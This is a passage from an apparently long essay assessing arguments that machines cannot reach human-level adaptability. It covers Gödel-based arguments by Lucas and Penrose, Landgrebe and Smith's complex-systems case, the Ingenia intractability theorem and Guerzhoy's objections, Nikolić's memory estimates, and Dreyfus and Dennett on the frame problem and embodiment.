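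Mathematicians might still be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) calls this very far-fetched. The algorithm would have to answer questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and answering such questions did not help our remote ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection is more likely to have favored a general ability to understand, which he considers non-computational. He also doubts that engineers could produce such an algorithm by training robots, because they would know the training procedure and could use it to construct the formal system behind the robots' mathematics.

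### Whether people are consistent and can know it

The argument depends on a person being able to see that the Gödel sentence G(F) is true, which is doubtful. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F proves that conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. This may be easy for a short list of axioms, but here F stands for whatever produces a person's reasoning. As Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, F might be as complex as the brain. It might be a huge network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no, with no recognizable axioms to check.

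In his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C.H. Whiteley calls Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley is usually credited with the sentence: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he says so. This hardly shows that other people have a mental power that Lucas lacks. Penrose considers sentences of this kind a travesty of his own argument, which concerns plain mathematical claims that some program never stops.

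The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. Lucas answers that everything is provable in an inconsistent formal system, whereas people do not assert just anything. When they notice a contradiction, they give up one side of it. He concludes that human inconsistencies are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. Penrose adds that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But people can correct only the contradictions they find. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic and did not know it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

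Turing had also remarked, in a passage that *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes, that the argument assumes a machine that makes no errors, and that intelligence doesn't require this. No computer can tell without error, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But a computer can start with the answer "it never stops", run the program, and change its answer if the program stops. Its answer is eventually right and stays right, although the computer can't always tell when that answer is final. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold both studied procedures of this kind in 1965. Such a machine could provisionally accept the Gödel sentence of its own proof system and, if the system was consistent, never have to withdraw it. Lucas considers machines that accept unproved statements provisionally, and replies that Gödel's method would apply to the rule for accepting them. However, the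 theorem limits only what a machine can assert without ever retracting anything, and people often retract what they have asserted.

*Shadows of the Mind* also gives an argument that does not require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician supposes, "I am F", meaning that F captures all her methods of proof. She knows her methods are sound, so if she is F, then F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added. G(F′) is therefore true. But she has reached this conclusion using only what F′ contains, and F′ cannot prove G(F′). She concludes that she is not F, whatever system F may be.

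Chalmers thinks this argument is much better than the earlier versions, but he traces the contradiction to the assumption that she knows she is sound. He imagines a reasoner who can do arithmetic, knows what it believes, and draws simple logical consequences. Arithmetic provides a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G". If the reasoner believed G, it would believe both that it believes G and that it does not, which is a contradiction. The reasoner can work this out, so if it is certain that it believes no contradictions, it concludes that it does not believe G. But that conclusion is equivalent to G, so it now believes G after all and has contradicted itself. Nothing in this derivation assumes that the reasoner is a computer, so an immaterial soul of the kind Descartes described would have the same problem.

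Penrose replies that the problem disappears if the reasoner may assert only claims that a particular program never stops. He imagines a reasoner that asserts such a claim exactly when it is true, and this reasoner can believe in its own soundness without contradiction. No computer could do what this reasoner does, however, and a computer restricted to the same kind of claim still couldn't prove its own soundness, by Gödel's result about consistency. So the dispute is over whether mathematicians have a kind of self-knowledge that a computer must lack. Penrose's main support is that mathematicians rightly trust their methods of proof. But Frege also trusted his methods, which turned out to be inconsistent, and a computer could be built to rely on its methods as much as mathematicians rely on theirs.

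### What Penrose's physics would have to show

If Penrose is right, something in the brain does what no Turing machine can do, an ability theorists call hypercomputation. A standard imaginary example is a machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the next, and so on. After two seconds it has taken infinitely many steps, so it can determine whether any given program ever stops. Nobody has built or found a hypercomputer.

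Penrose looks for a noncomputable process in a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity. In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. He thinks that a superposition of different arrangements of mass is unstable and soon collapses into one of them. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist, suggest that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and that the collapse would change the strengths of many synapses at once.

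Experimenters would have to show that gravity makes superpositions end in this way, that microtubules can sustain them in a living brain, and that the effect spreads from neuron to neuron. In 1996 Penrose called the last two a fundamental problem for the scheme. The selection would also have to follow a rule that no computer can follow, because an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers could imitate a selection made by chance. The proposals closest to Penrose's treat the selection as pure chance, and he admits that his reasons for expecting something else are far from conclusive. No direct test could settle whether the selection follows such a rule, because a computer could produce any finite list of results. Penrose answers that physicists would test the theory in other ways and then show mathematically that it is noncomputable, much as they concluded that Newton's physics is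 deterministic.

Penrose's own reasoning applies equally to an oracle machine, which is a Turing machine that receives correct answers about whether ordinary programs stop. It also applies to a machine that receives correct answers about whether oracle machines stop, and so on up a very long series. The missing physics would therefore have to go beyond all these machines, which Penrose says leads into "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic".

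Even if human thought depends on noncomputable physics, human-level artificial agents would not be impossible, since engineers might build a device that exploits the same physics, as Chalmers suggested. Lucas allows that a very complicated construction of valves and relays might answer its own Gödel question. He would say its builders had created a mind and it was no longer a machine, but it would still be artificial.

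### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue without relying on Gödel's theorem that machines cannot match human intelligence. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. To match human intelligence, engineers would need a model that predicts what the human brain and nervous system do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no mathematics can model these well enough because they form a complex system. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith 2025) keeps the same core argument. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) stresses that the obstacle is a lack of adequate models, so faster computers would not help.

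They distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", whose behavior explicit equations can capture. *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by the Swiss university USI on a lecture by Smith, gives planetary motion and a combustion engine as examples of logic systems. An engine is complicated, but it keeps the same parts and obeys the same rules. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, describes several properties that make a system complex in their sense. Its parts play different roles, as an enzyme and the energy-carrying molecule ATP do in a cell, and those roles can change over time. Several of the basic forces of physics act together in it. A steady supply of energy, such as food, keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its behavior depends on context.

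A complex system is also non-ergodic, which means that averages cannot be used to predict what it will do next. Dice are ergodic, because rolling one die a thousand times gives about the same averages as rolling a thousand dice once. Conversation is not, because what "fine" means depends on who says it and what came before, and an average over a million other conversations leaves that out. According to Smith's lecture, the examples used to train a machine learning system must vary as much as the situations it will later face. He thinks no such set of examples is possible for language or the mind. Engineers can still get partial results. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares what a machine can reproduce of the mind with what a forecast reproduces of the weather.

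The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They may be right that no one currently knows how to model complex systems fully, but they claim that doing so is mathematically impossible, like writing a program that decides whether any given program will stop. Mathematicians have proved that no such program can exist, whereas Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about modeling complex systems. They rely partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue that the necessary mathematics will never arrive. Rapaport adds that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

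Rapaport's other reply would matter even if Landgrebe and Smith had a proof. He argues that artificial intelligence needs cognition to be computable, meaning abilities such as reasoning, perceiving and learning, but does not need a full model of the brain that produces them in people. Nor does an agent have to reproduce any particular person, because human abilities vary and it only has to fall within their range. People themselves act on partial models of the world. In an example Rapaport borrows from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom of gas is doing and would find the information distracting. Rapaport does not show that all of cognition is computable, but the objection succeeds only if Landgrebe and Smith can show that some of it is not.

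### Whether a learning system needs a model of the brain

Evolution produced brains without using a model of a brain, and the engineers who built AlphaGo had no model of a champion's brain. They wrote a program that could improve at Go, and it acquired procedures that they could not have written themselves. In Turing's proposal for a child machine, people likewise write a program that can learn, and the program acquires further abilities through training.

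Landgrebe and Smith deny that this is learning in the human or animal sense. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they describe it as merely computing algorithms from optimization theory. They can fairly point out that a trained network is a mathematical model, even though no one wrote its equations by hand. But AlphaGo's network models Go positions and moves, not a brain, so they would have to show that no learned model can cope with an open-ended range of situations.

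Their first edition says that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did so, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. Penrose had likewise written in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage easy-flowing, intelligent-sounding dialogue. Language models on ordinary computers now do this routinely. Penrose also predicted that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose most computers that lacked understanding. This is harder to test, since he set no limit on how sensitive the questions might need to be.

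### Which abilities the arguments would limit

Even if Lucas's argument is sound, it shows very little about adaptability. He accepts that a machine could reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behavior, and he calls the question it cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". Learning a board game or a new job does not involve judging the Gödel sentence of one's own brain, a sentence that would probably be far too long for anyone to read. People also learn from external evidence, and Chalmers notes that a system could discover its own consistency this way without contradiction, because Gödel's theorem restricts only what it can prove from its own resources.

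Penrose's version of the objection would apply beyond mathematics if he is right that the understanding behind Gödel's proof is the same general ability that people use everywhere else. But he would then need evidence that ordinary learning depends on a noncomputable process. Gödel's theorem doesn't provide that evidence, and a computer might still learn the same tasks in another way.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about adaptability because it concerns situations that differ from anything in the training data. It is strongest against a model whose weights stay fixed after training while the world changes. People also start with a limited sample of situations, but they keep learning. A machine that did the same could correct its model, provided it learned fast enough to keep up with the changes.

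## The objection that human-like learning would take too long

A machine that keeps correcting its model of a changing world has to finish each correction before the world changes again. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is computable but argue that no machine could acquire it from data in a realistic amount of time. They offer what they describe as a mathematical proof of this. They call human-like machines possible in principle, meaning computable, but infeasible in practice. The stricter sense of "possible in principle" defined earlier also requires tractability. In that sense their proof, if correct, would be an obstacle in principle to building such a machine by learning from data.

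### NP-hardness

Suppose a host is deciding whom to invite to a party. Each of her friends makes three wishes and will be content if she grants at least one. One friend's wishes are that she invite Ann, invite Bob, and leave out Carl. If these are the only possible guests, there are eight guest lists, and this friend objects only to the one with Carl alone. The host can easily check all eight against everyone's wishes. With 300 possible guests there are about 10⁹⁰ lists, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but she can still quickly check any single list she is given.

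Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. The host's problem, which textbooks call 3-SAT, is NP-hard. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems have no efficient method, but nearly all computer scientists believe this and treat these problems as intractable.

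NP-hardness describes the difficulty of solving every case of a problem, but many individual cases are easy. For example, if none of the friends wants anyone left out, the host can satisfy them all by inviting everyone.

### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a human-like program on records of human behavior. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it, such as calling out to a stranger who has dropped a glove. Situations are encoded as strings of at most *n* zeros and ones, and behaviors are encoded as strings too. Ingenia can draw as many records as she likes from a probability distribution D, which describes what people do in different situations.

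She has to find a program A that takes up no more than K digits, a limit that stands for her computer's memory. If B is the set of all possible behaviors and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, a random guess would be right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better. For situations drawn from D, it must satisfy

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(*n*).

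The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, and it can shrink as situations get longer, provided it stays above 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. Suppose there are eight possible behaviors and people might show two of them in any given situation, so that chance is 25%. If situations are a thousand digits long and the margin is 1/*n*, a program that chooses a human-like behavior 25.1% of the time is good enough. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts, because its probability of finding such a program, δ(*n*), only has to meet the same kind of lower limit.

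The other conditions also make the task easier. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behavior comes from a computation, so a suitable program must exist. They also assume that every candidate program runs quickly, so any difficulty must lie in finding the right one.

### The proof

To show that Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a supply of strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and must say which of two things is true, given a promise that one of them is. Either an efficient program of at most *k* digits predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

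Telling the two cases apart can be hard, even though they are so different, because a short program that scrambles its input thoroughly can produce labels that look just like coin tosses to anyone who does not have the program. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) resolved a long-standing open question by proving that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, and the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance follows from this result.

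Now suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and set the size limit K equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method many times and collect the program that each run produces.
3. Test every program on fresh examples and keep the most accurate one.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

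When a perfect program exists, the learning method will at least occasionally find a program that beats chance. Even if only one run in a hundred succeeds, the probability that five hundred runs all fail is below 1%. When no short program beats chance, the method can't return one that does, and testing its output on enough fresh examples will show this. Each step is efficient, so the whole procedure would efficiently solve an NP-hard problem. If no such solution exists, Ingenia's method cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

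The proof works only if Ingenia's method must succeed on any distribution it receives, whether or not a human could have produced it. This is the proof's most important assumption, and it comes in the first step. As van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge, Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition, so the strings could come from anywhere.

### What the theorem would mean for present AI

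Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its general capacities, such as language or reasoning. They call such systems "decoys" and argue that, however much the systems improve, they will look human in casual tests but more rigorous tests will expose the difference. They also reject building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could efficiently model each capacity and efficiently join the results, they could efficiently model all of cognition, which would contradict the theorem.

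Those who raise this objection mainly dispute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close. They do not claim that thinking is something other than computation, and they leave open the possibility that everything a brain does is tractable once it has the right program. They do not object to programs for narrow problems with fixed rules, such as chess, and they want psychologists to keep using computational models to state and check theories.

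Some of their conclusions would go further than the theorem even if the proof were sound. NP-hardness describes how work grows as problems get larger without limit, and it doesn't give a size at which the work becomes unmanageable. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding from this that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI, since an NP-hardness proof is a good reason to stop looking for an efficient method that works in every case. But the post is right that such a result can't be turned into a forecast without further evidence.

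Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to believe for language. A random guess at the next word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, is almost always wrong, and language models do far better. Their advantage might disappear in much longer and more varied situations, but showing this would require testing them.

### Human behavior and arbitrary distributions

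Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behavior. In the proof, it is any distribution from which a program can draw samples in polynomial time. A method might learn well from human behavior but fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Such a method could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction.

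The difference matters because human behavior is highly structured. For instance, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy compares this to a special case of the host's problem, known as 2-SAT, in which each friend makes only two wishes. Leaving Ann out may then force the host to invite Bob, which may force her to leave out Carl. She can follow each chain until it ends or contradicts itself, and the work stays manageable however many guests there are. The three-wish problem is still NP-hard, but she doesn't have to solve it to plan her party.

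Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would rule out things that machines already do. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs labeled with the objects they show. Replacing "human behavior" with "ImageNet labels" would not change the mathematics, so the proof would imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

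Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while their theorem is about what happens as situations get longer. Guerzhoy's second example avoids this problem. A program can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, and the task stays easy for pictures of any size. The proof would apply to this task as well, so something must be wrong with the proof or with the way it represents the question.

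This criticism seems right that the theorem does not establish its advertised conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because Ingenia works under better conditions than any actual engineer. But Ingenia's method has to cope with arbitrary data, which may make its problem much harder than that of an actual engineer, who has to learn only from human data. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behavior is tractable, and nobody has proved that it is.

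### Whether the proof could be repaired

Van Rooij and colleagues require that a program be able to sample efficiently from the distribution, so it cannot be completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij also treated this restriction as significant in a post on X. He replies that it excludes very little. A program can efficiently generate gibberish that no person would ever say, so the restriction does not single out anything like human behavior.

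The usual model in learning theory, as Hirahara and Nanashima describe it in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, requires a learner to learn every function in a class from every distribution of examples. This is a good standard for guaranteeing that a method works, but a poor one for showing that a particular kind of learning is impossible, because a method that fails on just one contrived source of data does not meet it.

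To repair the proof, someone would first have to describe human behavior precisely enough to reason about it mathematically. Even then, a distribution over situations of limited length would be a single case, which can't be NP-hard because there is always a program that prints its answer. The proof would need an endless series of ever longer human situations, but every actual person has a finite life and deals with a limited range of situations. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless hold that human capacities are unbounded in principle.

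Someone could also argue that records of human behavior contain patterns that nobody could learn from examples. With pencil and paper, a patient person can carry out almost any procedure, perhaps including a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no one can feasibly work back from the result. Guerzhoy replies that the problem may become much easier if the records include the person's written working, and may also become easier if they include computer code for the same procedure. If the records leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, the learner's failure is not very interesting.

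A simpler reply is that a person who saw only the inputs and outputs of a hash function could not learn it either. An agent that failed at this would still have human-level adaptability, which requires learning only the kinds of things a person can learn.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with priors, the assumptions a learner starts with. No learner is best on every possible problem, but some are far better than others on problems of a particular kind. The 2012 network for ImageNet checked every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which suits photographs because a cat can appear anywhere in them. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find priors that suit human-level learning as well, but he notes that nobody has proved this impossible. A report on a talk about the work in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, leaves room for such priors by describing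 the learning problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

The dispute has not changed much since. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts skeptical arguments by the limit they invoke, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability. It presents the Ingenia proof as an example of an argument whose flaw formal analysis can reveal, but it relies on Guerzhoy's analysis and so does not independently test his criticism.

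### The reply that human brains exist

The existence of human brains doesn't by itself show that the problem is tractable, though many people's first reaction to the theorem is that it does. Van Rooij and colleagues already accept that a suitable program exists and may run quickly, but such a program could still be hard to find. A thief may have to try thousands of combinations to open a bicycle lock that its owner can open in a second.

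The reply is stronger if it is about children. A child is not born speaking a language or knowing how to behave in a shop, but she learns both in a few years from limited experience. Learning ordinary human behavior must therefore be feasible for a learner that starts as a child does. This is consistent with the theorem, because no child can learn from arbitrary distributions. But it means that a proof about learners in general can't settle whether engineers could build a learner with the right starting point.

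Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that finding the starting point is the hard part. Evolution produced it, but that took a very long time and may have depended on luck. This is a serious reason to expect difficulty, though it is a different argument from the theorem. Evolution also didn't have to reproduce a given record of human behavior, and any creature that coped well enough would have survived.

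If the human version of Ingenia's problem really were intractable, changing the goal from imitation to competence would not avoid the difficulty. Machines can improve without imitating people, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. But an agent with human-level abilities would, if asked, choose sensible human responses far more often than chance. Anyone who could efficiently produce such an agent from behavioral data would therefore have solved the human version of the problem.

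Using other kinds of data might avoid this problem. Ingenia sees only what people do, whereas researchers who want to emulate a brain also examine its wiring and activity. A related result suggests that this difference could matter a good deal. *How Hard is Cognitive Science?* (Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, 2021), as summarized in the blog post *Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), argues that inferring the processes behind observed behavior is intractable, and in some cases uncomputable, even with perfect and complete data. But an engineer doesn't have to identify the process people use, since a different one that produces the same abilities would do.

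### Counting the situations of adult life

Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, argues that the usual kind of learning machine would need far too much memory to deal with adult life. He begins with the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as many states as the system it controls. A car that could steer only left, for example, could not stay on a winding road.

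Nikolić distinguishes agents by how many levels of adjustment they have. A T2 agent has a policy, which turns what it senses into actions, and a learning process that slowly changes the policy. He thinks nearly all AI is T2. A T3 agent has another level between these two. Its slow learning builds a store of concepts, and these concepts adjust the policy to the situation in less than a second. He thinks the brain works this way.

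His estimate of what a T2 brain can do starts from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. At 4.6 bits per synapse, he calculates about 10¹⁵ different states. He then compares this number with the number of sentences and scenes adults have to tell apart. From a vocabulary of 15,000 words, there are about 2 × 10¹¹ sentences of the form noun-verb-noun. Adding an adjective before each noun brings the total to about 2 × 10¹⁸, which is already too many for his T2 brain, though he admits that most of these sentences would be meaningless. There are even more possible scenes, because each object can belong to any of perhaps 10,000 categories and can look different from one moment to the next. He calculates 10⁴⁸ possible scenes of three objects.

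He multiplies the T3 agent's 10¹² concept store states by its 10¹⁰ policy states to get 10²². He concludes that this is enough for human life and that no new algorithm could bring a T2 agent of reasonable size to human level.

The calculation has errors that undermine this conclusion. Three light switches have eight possible settings, because the two settings of each switch multiply. Synapse states multiply in the same way. For 10¹⁴ synapses with about 24 distinguishable strengths each, the number of possible states is 24 multiplied by itself 10¹⁴ times, which has more than a hundred trillion digits. Nikolić instead multiplied 24 by 10¹⁴. He estimates that a T2 brain would need 15 million kilograms of tissue to reach 10²² states, which he says is more than all living human brains combined. That is the weight of only about ten million brains, and on a correct count about six extra synapses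 would be enough.

His figure for scenes is also wrong. If each of three objects can belong to 10,000 categories and appear in 10,000 forms, there are 10²⁴ combinations, not 10⁴⁸. That is still more than the 10²² states of his T3 agent, so the T3 agent fails the test he used against the T2 agent.

He may really be counting stored templates, since he suggests thinking of memory as a set of patterns to compare with input. A brain with one template for every five-word sentence would run out of space. But this is the same argument Descartes made about organs, and it has the same answer. A program can store the 15,000 words once, along with a rule for combining them, and nothing about a T2 agent prevents it from learning such a rule.

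The idea of a middle level is still useful even though the numbers do not support it. Someone who joins a conversation about an unfamiliar game has to adjust within seconds, using general knowledge that took years to acquire. Nikolić thought that a machine able to do this would need methods beyond deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But in-context learning in language models looks rather like his middle level, because slowly trained weights determine how the model uses a rule it has just been given.

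## The objection that only living, embodied beings adapt as people do

Someone learning a new game can use her general knowledge only if the right piece comes to mind within seconds. She knows thousands of irrelevant things about trains, eggs and the weather, and she doesn't have to rule them out one at a time. Some critics of AI think that only a creature with a body and a way of life can pick out what matters in this way. Others add that only a creature that keeps itself alive can have goals of its own or discover new uses for things.

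### The frame problem

The frame problem, raised earlier as a reason to doubt that a general-purpose reasoner could work, began as a narrower problem in logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would choose actions by inferring, in a formal language, that a certain strategy would achieve its goal. Such a program needs information about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

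Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates this with an object that someone moves. The program has a rule for the object's new position, but it needs another rule to infer that a blue object is still blue. It needs similar rules for picking the object up and for giving it to someone. A single rule that blue things stay blue would be false, because someone might paint them. With fifty properties and twenty kinds of action, the program could need a thousand rules, nearly all of them about things that don't change.

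As a shortcut, programmers assumed that an action changes only what its definition mentions. But actions have side effects. If a man carries a plate of turkey to the table, and the definition of carrying mentions only the plate, the program will still record the turkey as being in the kitchen.

Philosophers now usually use the term "frame problem" more broadly. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" adapt to what is relevant in a given context. In Dennett's thought experiment, after two robots fail to save the power source on a wagon from a bomb, the designers teach a third to label each implication of a plan as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while the third robot is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore.

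More knowledge would not have saved these robots. Dennett imagines one that knows the exact probability of everything its plan might cause. The wagon's wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. The robot still has to pick out the figure about the bomb from all the others in time to use it.

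Dennett holds that anyone who wants to explain how people think has to solve the frame problem, not just those who build machines, and he credits AI researchers with discovering it. He also notes that people solve it imperfectly. They may plan how to move a piano, get it halfway up the stairs, and find an obstacle they could have foreseen. They get by partly because they check their progress and remember other people's mistakes. An artificial agent would likewise need only to be quick and usually right.

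### Dreyfus on skilled coping

One early proposal was to store descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, along with the facts that normally matter in each. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007) recalls that he thought this led to a regress, which he took as a sign that something was seriously wrong with the whole approach. To use its description of a birthday party, a program must first recognize that it is at one. For that, it would need another description of the facts that identify birthday parties, and a way to recognize when to use that description, and so on without end.

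Hubert Dreyfus's best example comes from *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey, past performance and competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Experienced bettors can see that such a fact matters when they come across it, even though it isn't something they usually consider.

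Dreyfus draws on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He argues that people mostly act through skilled coping, responding directly to a situation without consulting facts about it. A teacher whose classroom gets too warm opens a window. She doesn't first decide that the chalk dust in the corners is irrelevant, because experience has taught her to ignore it. Similarly, when someone knows a city well, her knowledge lies in how the streets look to her. On this account, learning changes what stands out, so the frame problem does not arise. What stands out also depends on a person's needs, size, ways of moving and culture.

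By 2007 some engineers had tried to build machines along these lines. Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots at MIT relied on constant sensor readings instead of an internal map, which could go out of date. Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, played a computer game by reacting to things according to their role. A block of ice close to its player, for example, triggered a rule with a response such as kicking it. Dreyfus welcomed both projects but thought they dodged the frame problem, because the designers had decided beforehand what could matter and neither system learned.

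He had more hope for a model by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded brain activity in rabbits as they sniffed. When a hungry rabbit finds a carrot, the connections between the active neurons strengthen. The next time it smells one, activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into a pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. According to Freeman, the pattern reflects what carrots have meant to this rabbit, not just their chemistry, and learning a new smell slightly shifts the patterns for all the others.

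Freeman programmed his model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus accepted that this might be a step toward the right kind of AI. His remaining objection in 2007 was that a program would learn to act intelligently in our world only if it included a model of a body very much like ours, with our desires, pains and cultural background. He thought there was no chance of building such a model, but that is a judgment about engineering, not a claim that computers are in principle unable to cope skillfully.

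### Rules and learned weights

Dreyfus's regress is a problem for programs that look things up in stored descriptions. A trained network has no separate step for finding the right description. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, notes that a standard language model does the same amount of computation in each pass through its network, whether the question is easy or hard. Page counts this as a weakness, but it also means the model does not slow down as training adds more facts to its weights. Dennett's third robot failed because it dealt with facts one at a time, which a network doesn't do.

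The network can be fast and still be wrong about what matters. Page cites a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues in which irrelevant context easily distracted language models. Those models failed to judge relevance, but people make such mistakes too, and a model that often judges relevance well already does better than one would expect from the regress argument.

In networks, as in Freeman's rabbits, learning one thing changes the response to others, which is the feature of the rabbits that Dreyfus most admired. Networks do this because many skills depend on the same weights. The effect is too strong, since new training can overwrite old skills, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Dreyfus also demanded that experience keep changing how the next situation looks to the learner. A model whose weights stay fixed after its release meets this demand only through in-context learning, which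 lasts until the session ends.

The argument about bodies is harder to assess. A language model has no body, but it learns from text by people who do, and who mostly write about what matters to them. It can learn from this text that a jockey's quarrel with the horse's owner might affect a race. Text is probably a much poorer guide to catching a ball or tying a shoelace, because people rarely describe what they feel in their hands. For these tasks, an agent presumably needs some kind of body and practice using it.

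If an artificial agent needs a body to adapt as people do, that body might not have to be much like ours. People born blind or without arms learn languages and trades and make friends. Dreyfus could reasonably reply that they still feel hunger and pain and grow up in a human culture. But this makes the shape of the body less important than needs and upbringing, which an engineer might supply in other ways.

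### The engine block and the coconut

An adaptable agent has to ignore almost everything and still notice a useful possibility that nobody has mentioned. Dennett quotes McCarthy's story about a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. Someone suggests walking upstream to a bridge, which is a silly answer to the puzzle but might be the best idea anyone has at a real river.

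Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can adapt as people do. Their argument is about affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possibilities for action that things offer to a particular agent. For example, a step affords climbing to someone with legs. They also count obstacles, such as a locked door, as affordances.

Their main example is an engine block, which was designed to propel a car. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold bottles of wine, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can say how many other uses it has, because they depend on what someone wants and what else is at hand. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so knowing that the block makes a good one reveals nothing about its corners. The argument then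 runs:

1. Nobody can list the uses of an object in advance or deduce them from one another.
2. An algorithm works within a predefined set of objects, properties and relations, and can produce novelty only by combining them.
3. So an algorithm cannot discover a use that was not already implicit in that set.
4. General intelligence requires discovering such uses.
5. So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

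Roli and colleagues apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut. It can't break the coconut by throwing it at a wall, and its only tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. A planning program could work out that the block would open the coconut if a programmer had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, but then the programmer would have made the discovery.

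Without those facts, the robot could try random movements. It might hit the block and find that the block is hard and sharp, or it might push the block to the left. Roli and colleagues ask how the robot could know that the first result is useful and the second is not. If the solution takes several steps, and the early steps bring no visible improvement, the robot can't tell that it is getting closer. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck, after an unknown length of time.

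### Whether a fixed set of possibilities prevents discovery

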